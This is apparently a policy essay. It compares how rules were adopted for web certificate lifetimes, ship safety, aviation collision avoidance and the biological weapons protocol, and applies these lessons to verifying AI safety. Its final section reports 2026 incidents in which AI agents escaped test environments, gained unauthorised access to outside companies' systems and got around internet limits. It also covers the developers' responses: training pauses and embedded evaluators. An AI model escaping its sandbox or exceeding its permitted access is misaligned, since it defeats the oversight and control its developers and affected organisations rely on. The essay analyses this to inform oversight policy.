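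Almost three years and five months had passed since the first vote on 398 days, although the procedure can be completed in 44 days. For the European AI standards, drafting took most of the time and voting very little. Here the text was ready from the start, and the issuers' votes explain much of the delay, but not all of it, because browser makers were also divided in 2017.

### From 398 days to 47

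In 2025 Apple proposed a much stricter limit, and this time no issuer voted against it. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) lists six issuers voting in favour that had opposed a 398-day limit in 2019: Certum, D-TRUST, GlobalSign, GoDaddy, Izenpe and SwissSign. The rule took effect on 16 May, 108 days after discussion began (Zacharopoulos, 2025, *Results of Review Period*).

According to *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025), the limit on certificate lifetimes falls to 200 days in March 2026, 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. By then an issuer will also have to repeat its check of a domain after 10 days, so a mistake that could once have lasted four and a half years should disappear within 57 days. The issuer SSL.com moved to 198-day certificates on 11 March 2026, as it reports in *398-Day Browser Limit for SSL/TLS Certificates Begins September 1, 2020*.

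The issuers' concern about extra work was reasonable. Suppose a company has 500 certificates and takes half an hour to renew each by hand. It would spend about 110 hours a year on renewals under the 825-day limit, 230 under the 398-day limit and 1,940, roughly a full-time job, under the 47-day limit. The 47-day limit is practical only for companies that automate renewal, and encouraging automation was one of its expected benefits.

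Some issuers still expressed doubts in the email thread where members voted, which Wilson (2025) opened with *Voting Period Begins*. IdenTrust abstained because it was not convinced that shorter lifetimes made certificates safer when the issuer had also checked the organisation's identity. Japan Registry Services supported the aim but was unsure the timetable was realistic.

The opposition may have disappeared for at least three reasons: automatic renewal had become more common, the final step was almost four years away instead of six or seven months, and issuers had seen Apple impose a limit after they voted one down. The tallies don't show how much each reason contributed. But the long timetable did meet the objection Cisco raised in 2017, so this was partly an ordinary compromise.

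### Public logs and the failures behind them

Browser makers introduced another safeguard, public logs of certificates, without waiting for issuers to approve it. The case for the logs grew out of a summer 2011 break-in at DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer. The intruder created more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's sites. Someone used the Google certificate to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all of them in Iran.

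In July, DigiNotar discovered the break-in but did not tell browser makers. They learned of it in late August, after a user in Iran reported a warning from Chrome, which had a built-in list of the keys Google's own sites used. Most other websites had no such protection. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt in September.

Google engineers then developed a system called Certificate Transparency. An issuer sends each certificate to public logs, and each log returns a signed timestamp. The browser rejects any certificate that lacks these timestamps. Anyone can search the logs, so a bank can look for certificates in its name that it never requested. The system makes a false certificate very hard to use in secret, but it does not stop an issuer from making one, and it depends on somebody checking the logs.

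The logs soon exposed problems at Symantec, then one of the largest issuers. In 2015 Google found that Symantec employees had created test certificates for Google's domains without permission. An outside researcher found more improper certificates in 2017, and Google announced that Chrome would gradually stop trusting Symantec's certificates. Symantec called Google's account of the problem exaggerated, but sold its certificate business to DigiCert later that year. Chrome completed the change in October 2018.

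Chrome began to require logging for all new certificates at the end of April 2018, and Apple did the same that October. Issuers had no vote on either decision, but Chrome's requirement still came almost seven years after the DigiNotar breach. Google first had to design the system, persuade organisations to run logs and give issuers time to connect to them. A safety test for AI would also need a lot of this kind of work, even if nobody could veto it.

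### Checking a domain from several places

An issuer normally checks that an applicant controls a domain by asking them to change something that only the domain's controller should be able to change, such as a file on the website. But an attacker who can redirect internet traffic may send the issuer's request to their own server and supply the file from there. The issuer would then give the attacker a genuine certificate for someone else's domain.

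In February 2022, thieves redirected traffic to obtain a certificate for a server that supplied code to KLAYswap, a South Korean cryptocurrency exchange. They used the certificate to deliver altered code and stole about $2 million.

The remedy is to repeat the check from several network locations, because redirecting traffic from all of them at once is much harder. *A Brief History of Multi-Perspective Issuance Corroboration* (Birge-Lee, Cimaszewski and colleagues, 2024) called this a promising idea while the CA/Browser Forum was still discussing it. Let's Encrypt was among those that voted for it in July 2024 (Gable, *Voting Period Begins*, 2024). The patent review began on 5 August (CA/Browser Forum, *Ballot SC-67 v3*, 2024).

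Issuers have had to use the checks since 15 March 2025, according to SecurityWeek. Since 15 September 2025, they have also had to refuse a certificate when too many locations disagree. The required number of locations rises in steps to five in December 2026, according to the issuer SwissSign.

This measure passed more easily than the 398-day limit, perhaps partly because issuers could make the extra checks themselves. SwissSign tells customers that they need to do nothing and may notice only a slight delay. A shorter certificate lifetime created work for customers, who could complain or switch issuers.

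Google's influence may also have helped. The company publishes its plans for certificates in a roadmap, "Moving Forward, Together", which Google's *New security requirements adopted by HTTPS certificate industry* describes as non-binding. But Google can later make such a plan a condition of trust, so issuers have a reason to take it seriously. The forum has since voted to retire 11 older ways of checking domains, including some that relied on phone calls, emails or postal mail (Google, 2025).

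### Why browser makers could end the deadlock

While the forum disagreed, the existing limit remained the default, which suited the issuers that had voted no. Apple changed that default through Safari. Issuers could still sell two-year certificates, but sites using them would not work properly in the browser.

Even a browser with a small share of users can make issuers follow its limit on certificate lifetimes. Suppose an online shop sells 1 million a month, a fifth of it to Safari users. A two-year certificate that Safari rejects would put 200,000 of monthly sales at risk to avoid one renewal every two years. No sensible shop would buy it, so issuers had to follow Apple's limit even for sites whose visitors mostly used other browsers.

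The test was also quick and precise. A browser can subtract a certificate's start date from its end date without an auditor or the issuer's cooperation, and anyone who does the same gets the same answer.

Even so, the issuer writes the start date and could try to avoid a new rule by entering an earlier one. Google wrote in its 2019 proposal that past and present members of the forum had backdated certificates several times. Logs help catch this because they record when each certificate arrived. They can also help when a browser does not enforce a rule automatically. Wayne Thayer, who had worked for Mozilla, noted in the 2020 discussion that anyone could find certificates over the limit in the logs, and that Mozilla's policy would then require the issuer to publish an incident report. Sleevi reported in *GoDaddy* that some of the company's certificates broke the 398-day limit.

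Action by a gatekeeper also has drawbacks. The 2020 discussion includes complaints that Apple had presented its decision at a meeting days before publishing details, which left outsiders to rely on rumours. Another participant, Doug Beattie, found that Apple's email, support article and written policy did not clearly agree on what would happen to an issuer that broke the rule. A forum ballot would have set out the exact wording for discussion before the vote. If Apple had chosen a bad limit, issuers and website owners could have complained but could not have outvoted Apple.

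### Possible gatekeepers for AI

No company in AI controls access to users the way browser makers do. Several kinds of business could refuse to deal with a developer that had not passed a safety test, but the developer could usually reach customers another way.

| Possible gatekeeper | What it could refuse | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Computing power, or a place in its catalogue of models | Use another provider or its own data centre |
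| App store | An app for phones and tablets | Offer the model through a website or directly to businesses |
| Large buyer | A contract | Sell to other customers |
| Insurer | Cover, or a lower premium | Bear the risk itself |

Cloud providers probably come closest, because advanced models need a lot of computing power and few companies can supply it. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested in leading developers and also build their own models. A strict test could reduce the value of their investments, and a test that only their rivals failed would look like an attempt to exclude competitors. Google also runs a certificate issuer, but certificates are a tiny part of its business. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the files needed to run it, other people can use the model on their own machines instead of a cloud provider's.

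An app store can inspect an app before accepting it, but the AI model it uses usually runs on the developer's servers, and the developer can replace the model without submitting a new app.

The comparison is weakest on the test itself, because a browser can read a certificate's expiry date, but a model contains no reliable record of how often it will help someone build a weapon. A cloud provider could instead look for a signed record showing that an approved laboratory had tested this version of the model in the past 90 days. That check would be easy to automate, and the time limit would address the problem of outdated audits. But the signature would show only who vouched for the model. DigiNotar's false certificates also had valid signatures, so somebody would have to check the laboratories.

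Browser makers also had a stronger commercial reason to act than cloud providers do, since false certificates harm the people who use their browsers. A model that helps a terrorist could harm people who have never used the model or the cloud service it runs on. The cloud provider may lose few customers by hosting that model, and could lose many by refusing a popular one.

Replacing a rejected product is also harder in AI. A website can usually get a new certificate from another issuer within minutes, often for free. A business that has built its software around one model might need months to switch, and the alternatives might work less well. Even with certificates, Google took more than a year and a half to withdraw trust from Symantec because so many websites depended on it. A cloud provider that found a serious fault in a widely used model would face stronger pressure to grant extensions,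 and the developer would know this.

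## Voting rules in shipping, aviation and biological arms control

Apple could end the dispute over certificate lifetimes because nearly all websites need to work in its browser. Nobody has similar power over the countries that negotiate safety treaties, since a country can refuse to join. The international bodies for shipping and aviation can still adopt technical rules within two or three years, because a new rule takes effect unless enough governments object. Negotiators on biological weapons needed every government's agreement, and in 2001 one government's refusal ended more than six years of work on inspections.

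### Ship safety amendments that never took effect

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, administers the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), which sets minimum standards for the construction, equipment and operation of ships. The 1960 version came into force in May 1965, a year after 15 countries, including seven with large merchant fleets, had accepted it.

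Amending the convention was harder than creating it. The text in i-law's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, 1960* required two-thirds of the parties to accept an amendment in writing, including two-thirds of the governments on IMO's Maritime Safety Committee. The amendment took effect 12 months later. If 90 countries had joined, a change to the rules on lifeboats would have needed 60 acceptances, four times as many as the whole convention had needed, and the number would have kept rising as more countries joined.

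Governments adopted amendments in 1966, 1967, 1968, 1969, 1971 and 1973, but none came into force. IMO's *Conventions* attributes the delays to the two-thirds requirement.

Under the usual procedure, these amendments went out to governments for acceptance only after winning two-thirds majorities in both the Maritime Safety Committee and IMO's Assembly. Each government then had to accept them formally, and might first have to change its own laws. A government that supported an amendment but put off the paperwork delayed it just as much as one that opposed it. The treaty records don't show how many governments were in each position.

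Governments eventually replaced the convention with a 1974 version that included all the stalled amendments. It took effect on 25 May 1980, about 14 years after IMO's members had adopted the first of those amendments.

### How tacit acceptance works

The 1974 convention reversed the default for most technical rules through tacit acceptance, under which an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough members object. The full procedure appears in i-law's *2004 Amendments to the International Convention*. IMO circulates a proposal at least six months before the Maritime Safety Committee considers it. Every party to the convention may take part, and two-thirds of those present and voting must approve the text. The amendment counts as accepted after two years, or after a different period of at least one year if the committee chooses one, and takes effect six months later.

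Objections stop the amendment only if they come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties whose fleets make up at least half the gross tonnage of the world's merchant shipping. A small group could meet the tonnage test because a few countries, such as Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, register a large share of the world's ships.

Suppose the convention has 150 parties. After the committee adopts an amendment, 60 governments accept it, 30 object and 60 never reply. The amendment fails under the 1960 rule, which requires 100 acceptances. It takes effect under the 1974 rule, which requires 51 objections to block it, provided the 30 objectors have less than half the tonnage. The outcomes differ because the 1974 rule counts the 60 silent governments as accepting.

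The 30 objectors do not have to follow the amendment, and any other government can delay applying it by up to a year. But other countries need not recognise the safety certificates of an objector's ships on the matters the amendment covers, so a shipowner could face problems in a foreign port even though its own government had rejected the rule.

The minimum wait after adoption is normally 18 months, and IMO reports that amendments generally take effect within 18 to 24 months. The 2004 amendments took slightly longer, from 20 May 2004 to 1 July 2006. The committee writes the date into the resolution, so everyone knows it in advance. For example, a resolution published by the UK government (2020) said that a change to the code on life-saving appliances would count as accepted on 1 July 2015 unless enough governments objected first.

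Shipping changed in other ways between the 1960s and the 1980s, so the new default may not explain all of the improvement. But IMO has kept the old rule for amendments to its own founding convention, which allows a comparison. An amendment of November 1991, which gave one of its committees a permanent legal basis, took 17 years to come into force, in December 2008, according to i-law's *Amendments to the IMO Convention*. During that period, IMO was routinely bringing ship safety rules into force within two years. A further set of amendments to the convention, adopted in December 2021, is listed as "not yet in force" in i-law's *Amendments to Articles 16, 17, 18, 19 and 81*. The comparison is imperfect, because governments have less reason to hurry over a committee's legal status than over safety rules.

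Tacit acceptance also still requires a committee vote first. If 60 governments vote, 21 can defeat an amendment before it reaches the tacit acceptance stage. Opponents can also ask for more time. In October 2025, IMO's members voted 57 to 49 to postpone for a year a decision on charging ships for greenhouse gas emissions, a measure that would have used the same procedure.

The new default does not apply to the first chapter of SOLAS, which contains the general rules on surveying ships and issuing certificates. Amendments to that chapter still need express acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, so the part of the convention that most resembles a verification requirement is among the hardest to change. When governments wanted to harmonise the timetable for surveys in 1988, they wrote a separate protocol that also required express acceptance. It took effect in February 2000, more than 11 years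 later.

### Aviation standards and declared differences

At the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, a small Council adopts standards and other member states have only a weak right to object. Adoption requires the support of two-thirds of the Council's members. Other states then have three months to disapprove, and the standard becomes effective about four months after adoption unless a majority of all member states has disapproved. According to ICAO, no standard has ever been blocked this way.

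ICAO's Council had 36 members until 2026, when an amendment to the organization's founding treaty expanded it to 40. *allAfrica's Ethiopia Wins Seat On Expanded UN Aviation Council With 133 Votes* reports the election of the four new members on 20 November. Adopting a standard takes two-thirds of the Council, or 27 of 40 votes, so 14 members can block one by withholding support. Once adopted, a standard would still take effect even if 96 of ICAO's 193 member states disapproved.

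A state that dislikes a standard can opt out more easily than it can organise a majority against it. To opt out, it notifies ICAO of a "difference" between its own rules and the standard, at least a month before the standard applies. If 60 states do this, the standard still applies in the other 133. This option probably helps explain why no majority has ever formed against a standard.

ICAO estimates that a proposed standard takes about two years to reach adoption. The standard normally applies about eight months after that. ICAO has more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices, so it could hardly keep them up to date if each change needed 129 formal acceptances.

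The amendment that added four seats to the ICAO Council needed formal acceptance from 128 states. Governments signed it in October 2016, and Ecuador supplied the 128th ratification nine years and eight months later, on 12 June 2026 (ICAO, *International community enhances governance global aviation*, 2026).

### Collision-avoidance equipment

Equipment that warns pilots of an approaching aircraft took far longer to become compulsory worldwide than ICAO's usual two years and eight months, although no vote held it up for long. The equipment sends a radio signal to the transponders of nearby aircraft, calculates the distance from their replies, and divides it by the closing speed to estimate the time left before the aircraft meet. Two aircraft 10 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have 40 seconds. If the time gets too short, the equipment issues an instruction to climb or descend.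 If both aircraft have it, the two units coordinate so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends.

Engineers began work on collision avoidance systems after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing 128 people according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Early designs worked in staged tests, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the airlines concluded that they would give too many false alarms near busy airports. The FAA stepped up its efforts after another collision, over San Diego in 1978, and in 1981 it chose the design that became the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS).

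Piedmont Airlines tested a prototype collision-avoidance system in 1982 on about 900 hours of scheduled flights, with the displays hidden from the pilots. In 1987 it flew about 1,200 more hours with the displays visible. According to the FAA, safety studies predicted that the system would cut near mid-air collisions by more than 90%, though it would also cause a few. Regulators therefore had good evidence of a large net benefit before they made the equipment compulsory, whereas AI committees seldom have such evidence for a safety test.

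In August 1986 an airliner and a small private aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, killing 82 people, according to FlightGlobal. A year later the FAA proposed requiring a collision-avoidance system, and on 30 December 1987 Congress required it by law. The law, as the FAA quotes it, gave the agency 18 months to certify the system and airlines another 30 months to install it on passenger aircraft with more than 30 seats. That period ended on 30 December 1991, the deadline the FAA set in its 1989 rule.

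In 1988, amid doubts about the timetable, a Senate subcommittee asked the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on science, to examine whether the schedule could affect safety. After OTA reported in 1989, Congress moved the deadline to the end of 1993. Airlines started using the equipment in 1990, and their experience led to a revised version in May 1993 that gave fewer false alarms at low altitude and corrected a fault in its logic. The extra two years let engineers fix these problems before every large airliner had to carry the system. But the problems were found through use, and engineers would have learned much less if early installation had been banned.

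The American rule also covered foreign airlines flying to the United States, so many long-distance aircraft in Europe and Asia soon had the equipment too. In 1995 European governments agreed on their own requirement, to begin in 2000, and countries including Argentina, Australia, India and Japan also introduced requirements.

The worldwide rule came later. ICAO's *Historical and Future Role of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)* (2003) gives the main dates. ACAS is the international name for the same kind of equipment.

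| Date | Step | Years since the San Diego collision |
|---|---|---|
| September 1978 | Collision over San Diego | 0 |
| August 1986 | Collision over Cerritos | 8 |
| December 1987 | US law requires the equipment | 9 |
| December 1993 | Deadline for large passenger aircraft in US airspace | 15 |
| November 1995 | ICAO adds technical specifications to its standards | 17 |
| November 1996 | ICAO adds a duty to carry the equipment | 18 |
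| January 2003 | The duty applies to aircraft over 15,000 kg or with more than 30 passengers | 24 |
| January 2005 | The duty applies to aircraft over 5,700 kg or with more than 19 passengers | 26 |

ICAO's voting rules can explain little of this delay, which came mostly from engineering problems and the transition period that governments chose. The objection period lasts three months, while airlines had more than six years between the 1996 amendment and the first worldwide deadline. ICAO was also still revising the specifications in 1998, partly because the equipment's signals were interfering with air traffic control radar near large airports.

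On 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people, although both carried collision-avoidance equipment. One crew had followed an air traffic controller's instruction instead of the equipment's. At the time, ICAO had no rule on which instruction pilots must obey, although its training guidance warned against manoeuvring in the opposite direction to the equipment's advice. In May 2003, ICAO changed its procedures to require pilots to follow the equipment.

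### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no measures for verifying that countries comply, Whitehair and Brugger note in a report on the negotiations to add them. Its members decided in 1994 to negotiate such measures. More than 50 countries regularly sent delegates to the resulting Ad Hoc Group, which began work in 1995 and operated by consensus.

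By 2001 the group had a 343-page working draft full of disputed passages. Its chairman, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, wrote a 218-page compromise under which countries would declare certain laboratories and factories, inspectors would visit some of them, and governments could ask for an investigation if they suspected a violation. In *A Turning Point to Nowhere?*, Rissanen (2001) counted about 50 countries, nearly all the participants, that accepted this text as a basis for finishing the work.

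On 25 July Donald Mahley, the head of the American delegation, announced that the United States would not support the text "even with changes". *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol (2001)* gives his reasons.

His main argument was that inspections suited to chemical weapons would not work for biology. The ingredients of chemical weapons come from a limited number of factories with recognisable equipment, so inspectors can list and visit them all. But almost any sizeable biological laboratory could make a weapon, and the United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands. Countries would declare only some of these sites, and inspectors would visit only some of those declared. Most visits would also be to countries unlikely to have a weapons programme.

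Suppose a country has 10,000 relevant sites, declares 200 of them and receives 10 visits a year. A site picked at random has a one-in-1,000 chance of a visit in any year, and about a 1% chance over a decade. A government could reduce the chance of a visit to a secret programme further by not declaring its site.

Mahley also argued that visits could reveal trade secrets, such as a factory's capacity or the layout of its production line, and expose weaknesses in American defences against biological attack. He said the United States had studied the most intrusive inspections physically possible and found that even these would not give reliable information. Opponents of the 398-day certificate limit had asked for a longer timetable, which the members could negotiate. The other countries had no similar compromise to offer the United States, because a stricter text would have strengthened its objection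 about secrets and a weaker one would have strengthened its objection about usefulness.

### The replies to the United States

Brazil answered that no treaty could be foolproof. Australia replied that the protocol would still make cheating harder, and it thought the draft protected confidential information well enough. Rissanen reports that the European Union also rejected the American view that the drawbacks outweighed the benefits.

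Some Americans agreed with the critics, including former ambassador Leonard, who was also a witness when Mahley testified to Congress two weeks before the announcement. According to the published version of Mahley's testimony, *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001), Leonard accepted that the protocol had clear flaws but believed that completing it would make the United States safer.

The two sides disagreed about how much an imperfect inspection is worth. Mahley's point about random visits is strong if visits are the only check, as in the example above, but the protocol's supporters were relying on several measures together. A government that left a large laboratory off its declaration would risk a defector or a satellite picture revealing it, and other governments then demanding an investigation. Nobody could reliably estimate that risk, so each side could reasonably believe that the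 evidence supported its position.

Iran accused the United States of inconsistency for insisting that the protocol was about disarmament, not trade, while demanding protection for commercial secrets. Iran also complained that the group could have saved years of work if the Americans had taken this position openly at the start. Mahley had already answered this charge, saying that the United States had raised the same concerns since 1995.

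The United States was probably not the only obstacle. In his statement, Mahley quoted another delegation's demand to abolish separate export controls on biological equipment, which Western countries were unlikely to accept. Australia said the talks had depended on much more than the American position, because other delegations also disagreed and some had never shown much urgency. The group might have failed even without the announcement, though Tóth's text had more support that week than ever before.

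### Why the other countries stopped

The consensus rule let the United States stop the Ad Hoc Group from adopting the text. The other 50 or so countries could still have signed a treaty among themselves, but they considered this and decided against it. According to Rissanen, many diplomats thought an agreement would be meaningless without the United States, which had the largest biotechnology industry. Some also expected China and Russia to stay out if the United States did, which would leave only the protocol's strongest supporters subject to inspection.

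A lower voting threshold would therefore have changed less than it seems. Under a two-thirds rule, the group could have adopted the protocol by 50 votes to one, but the United States could still have declined to ratify it and kept inspectors out of American laboratories.

The group spent its remaining three weeks on a report of its work. Some countries wanted the report to blame the United States, and the session ended on 18 August without agreement even on the report.

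In December 2022 the convention's members set up a working group on strengthening it, including on compliance and verification. This group also needs consensus, and by the end of 2024 it had not agreed on a verification mechanism.

### Thresholds and defaults compared

| Procedure | Who can block | What happens if nobody acts | Who checks compliance | Time from proposal to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
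| Amendments to SOLAS 1960 | More than a third of the parties, by not accepting | The amendment has no effect | The ship's own country, with some checks in foreign ports | Never; the same rules took effect in a new convention, about 14 years after the first amendment |
| Technical amendments to SOLAS 1974 | More than a third of the votes in committee; afterwards, more than a third of the parties or half the world's tonnage | The amendment takes effect | As above | Usually 2 to 2.5 years |
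| ICAO standards | More than a third of the Council; afterwards, a majority of member states | The standard takes effect | National authorities, whose work ICAO audits | About 2.7 years; more than 15 for collision avoidance, counting from the US notice in 1987 |
| Biological weapons protocol | Any participating state | There is no protocol | Nobody | Never; the talks lasted about 6.5 years |

The 1960 and 1974 maritime conventions have similar thresholds but very different results. Under either one, more than a third of the parties could block an amendment. They could do this by staying silent under the 1960 convention, but the 1974 convention requires them to object in writing.

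Tacit acceptance therefore works well when governments are inattentive, mildly reluctant or slowed by their parliaments, but it does much less against a determined opponent. If the biological weapons protocol had been subject to tacit acceptance, the United States would have objected and stayed outside the rules. Tacit acceptance also depends on earlier consent. Governments agreed to have their silence count as acceptance when they joined the 1974 convention, and the biological weapons negotiators had no such agreement.

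### From adoption to enforcement

A rule that takes effect quickly may still cover few ships at first. Unless an amendment provides otherwise, new requirements for ships' structure apply only to ships whose construction begins after the amendment takes effect. If owners replace 4% of the fleet each year, such a requirement covers only 40% of ships after a decade. In aviation, a paper for ICAO's Assembly contains a request for the Council to find out why countries around the world struggle to meet the dates when certain standards start to apply.

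IMO has no power to enforce its conventions. IMO's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), 1974* explains that the country where a ship is registered must make sure that it complies and issue certificates as proof. A registry that earns fees from shipowners may be reluctant to inspect their ships closely. The convention therefore lets officials in a foreign port inspect a ship if they have clear grounds to think it does not match its certificates, and detain it until it can sail safely. In one field, seafarer training, amendments that took effect in 1997 gave IMO the authority to judge whether each country's training and examinations meet the requirements.

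A state differs from a company most in its ability to refuse inspection. A company that refuses to admit a safety inspector can face a fine, a search warrant or the loss of its licence, but no police force has authority over a state, and other governments can only respond with measures such as sanctions or a refusal to trade. A state can therefore block verification either by vetoing the text or by accepting it and then turning the inspectors away.

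Ships and aircraft partly avoid this problem because they travel. A ship must eventually enter a foreign port, and an airline that wanted to fly to the United States after 1993 had to carry the equipment regardless of its own government's position. Laboratories stay in one country, so other governments can't impose requirements on them in this way.

AI systems resemble ships in some ways and biodefence laboratories in others. European regulators can demand test results as a condition of selling a model in Europe, much as a port can check a foreign ship, and they can also test the model themselves. But they would need the developer's cooperation, and perhaps its government's, to inspect the computers on which it trains new models or to examine a system that it uses only internally. A military system that is never sold would be as hard for foreigners to inspect as a biodefence laboratory.

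## When repeated failures change the outcome

Many stricter rules in web security and aviation followed a failure, such as the break-in at DigiNotar or the collision over Cerritos. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into another company's systems, and within five months AI developers, state governments and the White House had all responded. It is much less clear that this incident changed anything in the committees that write AI standards.

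### How a failure can end a deadlock

The most direct effect of a failure is to reveal a risk. A committee member who thought a test unnecessary may vote for it after seeing what it could have prevented. But the failure does not persuade a member who already understood the risk and opposed the test because of its cost.

A failure can still make holding out expensive for that member. Customers may ask for test results, and insurers may raise their prices. New participants, such as victims, prosecutors and auditors looking for work, may also join the dispute, and they have less reason to accept a compromise that suited the old members.

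The threat of legislation can push a developer to settle even if no law passes. The developer in the earlier example saved 1.3 million a month while its committee argued about a test. Suppose a law would cost it 60 million more than the committee's version. If the chance of such a law is 1% a month, waiting has an expected cost of 0.6 million a month, and the developer keeps stalling. If a failure raises the chance to 3%, the expected cost rises to 1.8 million a month, and the developer does better to settle. The expected cost of waiting equals the savings at about 2.2% a month.

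### Birkland's evidence

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied how disasters change policy. He calls them "focusing events": sudden, fairly rare events that do harm or suggest worse harm to come, affect a particular place or group, and become known to officials and the public at about the same time. Because everyone learns of them at once, opponents of reform find it harder to keep the subject off the agenda.

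Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, largely through testimony to the US Congress. Scientists and engineers had organised around earthquakes, and they used the hearings after each one to argue for prevention. Hurricanes had no comparable group, and those hearings focused more on relief. He concluded that disasters advance reform most when an organised group is ready to use them.

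Oil spills are his best example of a broken deadlock. Congress had argued for about 14 years over a general spill liability law, partly over whether it should override stricter state laws. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act with no votes against the final text. The president signed it in August 1990, 17 months after the spill. The law also required double hulls on new tankers. Congress had done much of the drafting and bargaining before the accident, which helps explain the speed.

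This evidence concerns a national legislature, and testimony at hearings is a better measure of attention than of adoption. A standards committee has less public exposure than Congress, so a disaster may put less pressure on its members. The harm in an AI failure can also be hard to see. After the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the industry could cite the small release of radiation as evidence that the safety systems had worked. A developer can make a similar argument if its agents break into a computer system but destroy nothing.

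### Why a second failure can matter more

People can dismiss one failure as an isolated error, but a second makes that explanation less likely. Suppose a committee member thinks there is a 1% chance that developers' safeguards have a widespread weakness. A serious failure has a 40% chance of happening in any year if the weakness exists and a 2% chance if it doesn't. After a failure in one year, the member should raise their estimate of the chance of a widespread weakness to 17%, and after another the next year, to 80%. A member who supports requiring verification only when that chance is at least 50% would still vote against it after the first failure but for it after the second.

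A second failure is weaker evidence if it has the same narrow cause as the first, such as a faulty tool that two companies bought from one supplier. It is also weaker evidence if people found it only because they started looking after the first.

Having a technical solution ready can matter as much as persuading people to require one. The midair collision over San Diego prompted American regulators to step up work on collision-warning equipment, and they had a design that Congress could require by the time of the Cerritos collision eight years later.

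### The AI incidents of 2026

Agents in a cybersecurity test escaped a supposedly isolated environment and gained access to the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the intrusion to 11–13 July. California later filed a complaint against OpenAI alleging that about 700 agents took part, according to IBTimes UK's summary in *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

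At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had also left test environments and entered outside organisations' systems. Google and Meta disclosed unauthorised access during tests too. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a wave of such admissions after the July intrusion, including one about OpenAI's access to an Australian government website.

These disclosures weaken the idea that one careless company was to blame, and OpenAI has used them in its defence. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman said the California lawsuit seemed to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. That may help OpenAI in court, but it is also a good argument for a rule that covers every developer.

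The disclosures do not show that failures were becoming more frequent. According to Anadolu Agency (July 2026), Anthropic's incidents dated back to April, before the intrusion at Hugging Face. The publicity in July may have led companies to search their records and find older cases.

### What the companies promised

The first responses were pauses in training. According to the August Axios report *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, OpenAI said on 18 August that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks. Anthropic said in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

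A later incident seems to have led to a broader pause at OpenAI. On 20 September an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. OpenAI then said it would pause all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). This fits the idea that repeated failures matter, although the Associated Press linked the same pause to incidents from the summer.

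Both companies also promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the commitment on 12 September, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would match it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the July failure, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo evaluates models for a living and wanted this work, but the timing of the failure supports its argument.

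Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, had started receiving employee-like access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models.

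The terms of publication determine whether Anthropic can veto an evaluator's findings. It cannot block METR's, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Anthropic is also developing two lower tiers of access. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public, but those in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier, so Anthropic could block an unfavourable review. SecureBio had already published a pilot review of one Anthropic risk report, and in October it was reviewing a chapter of the next. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader rights after that second review. Anthropic is also in early talks about making Hugging Face, which was harmed by another developer's failure, an evaluator.

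On 16 November, OpenAI named four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo will place six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine their own alignment or controls. Apollo may publicly explain the limits of its work, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). Transluce will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

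These terms look narrower than Altman's promise. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and chooses which staff Apollo may interview. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the magazine took these details from the announcements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the pilot did not meet the September commitment. OpenAI calls the pilot a first phase, so access may still widen.

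Money can also compromise an evaluator. Anthropic pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, and the two already run a joint business group. In an open letter reported in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for access, reporting and funding. A standards body could write them, but for now each developer negotiates its own.

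### The White House accord

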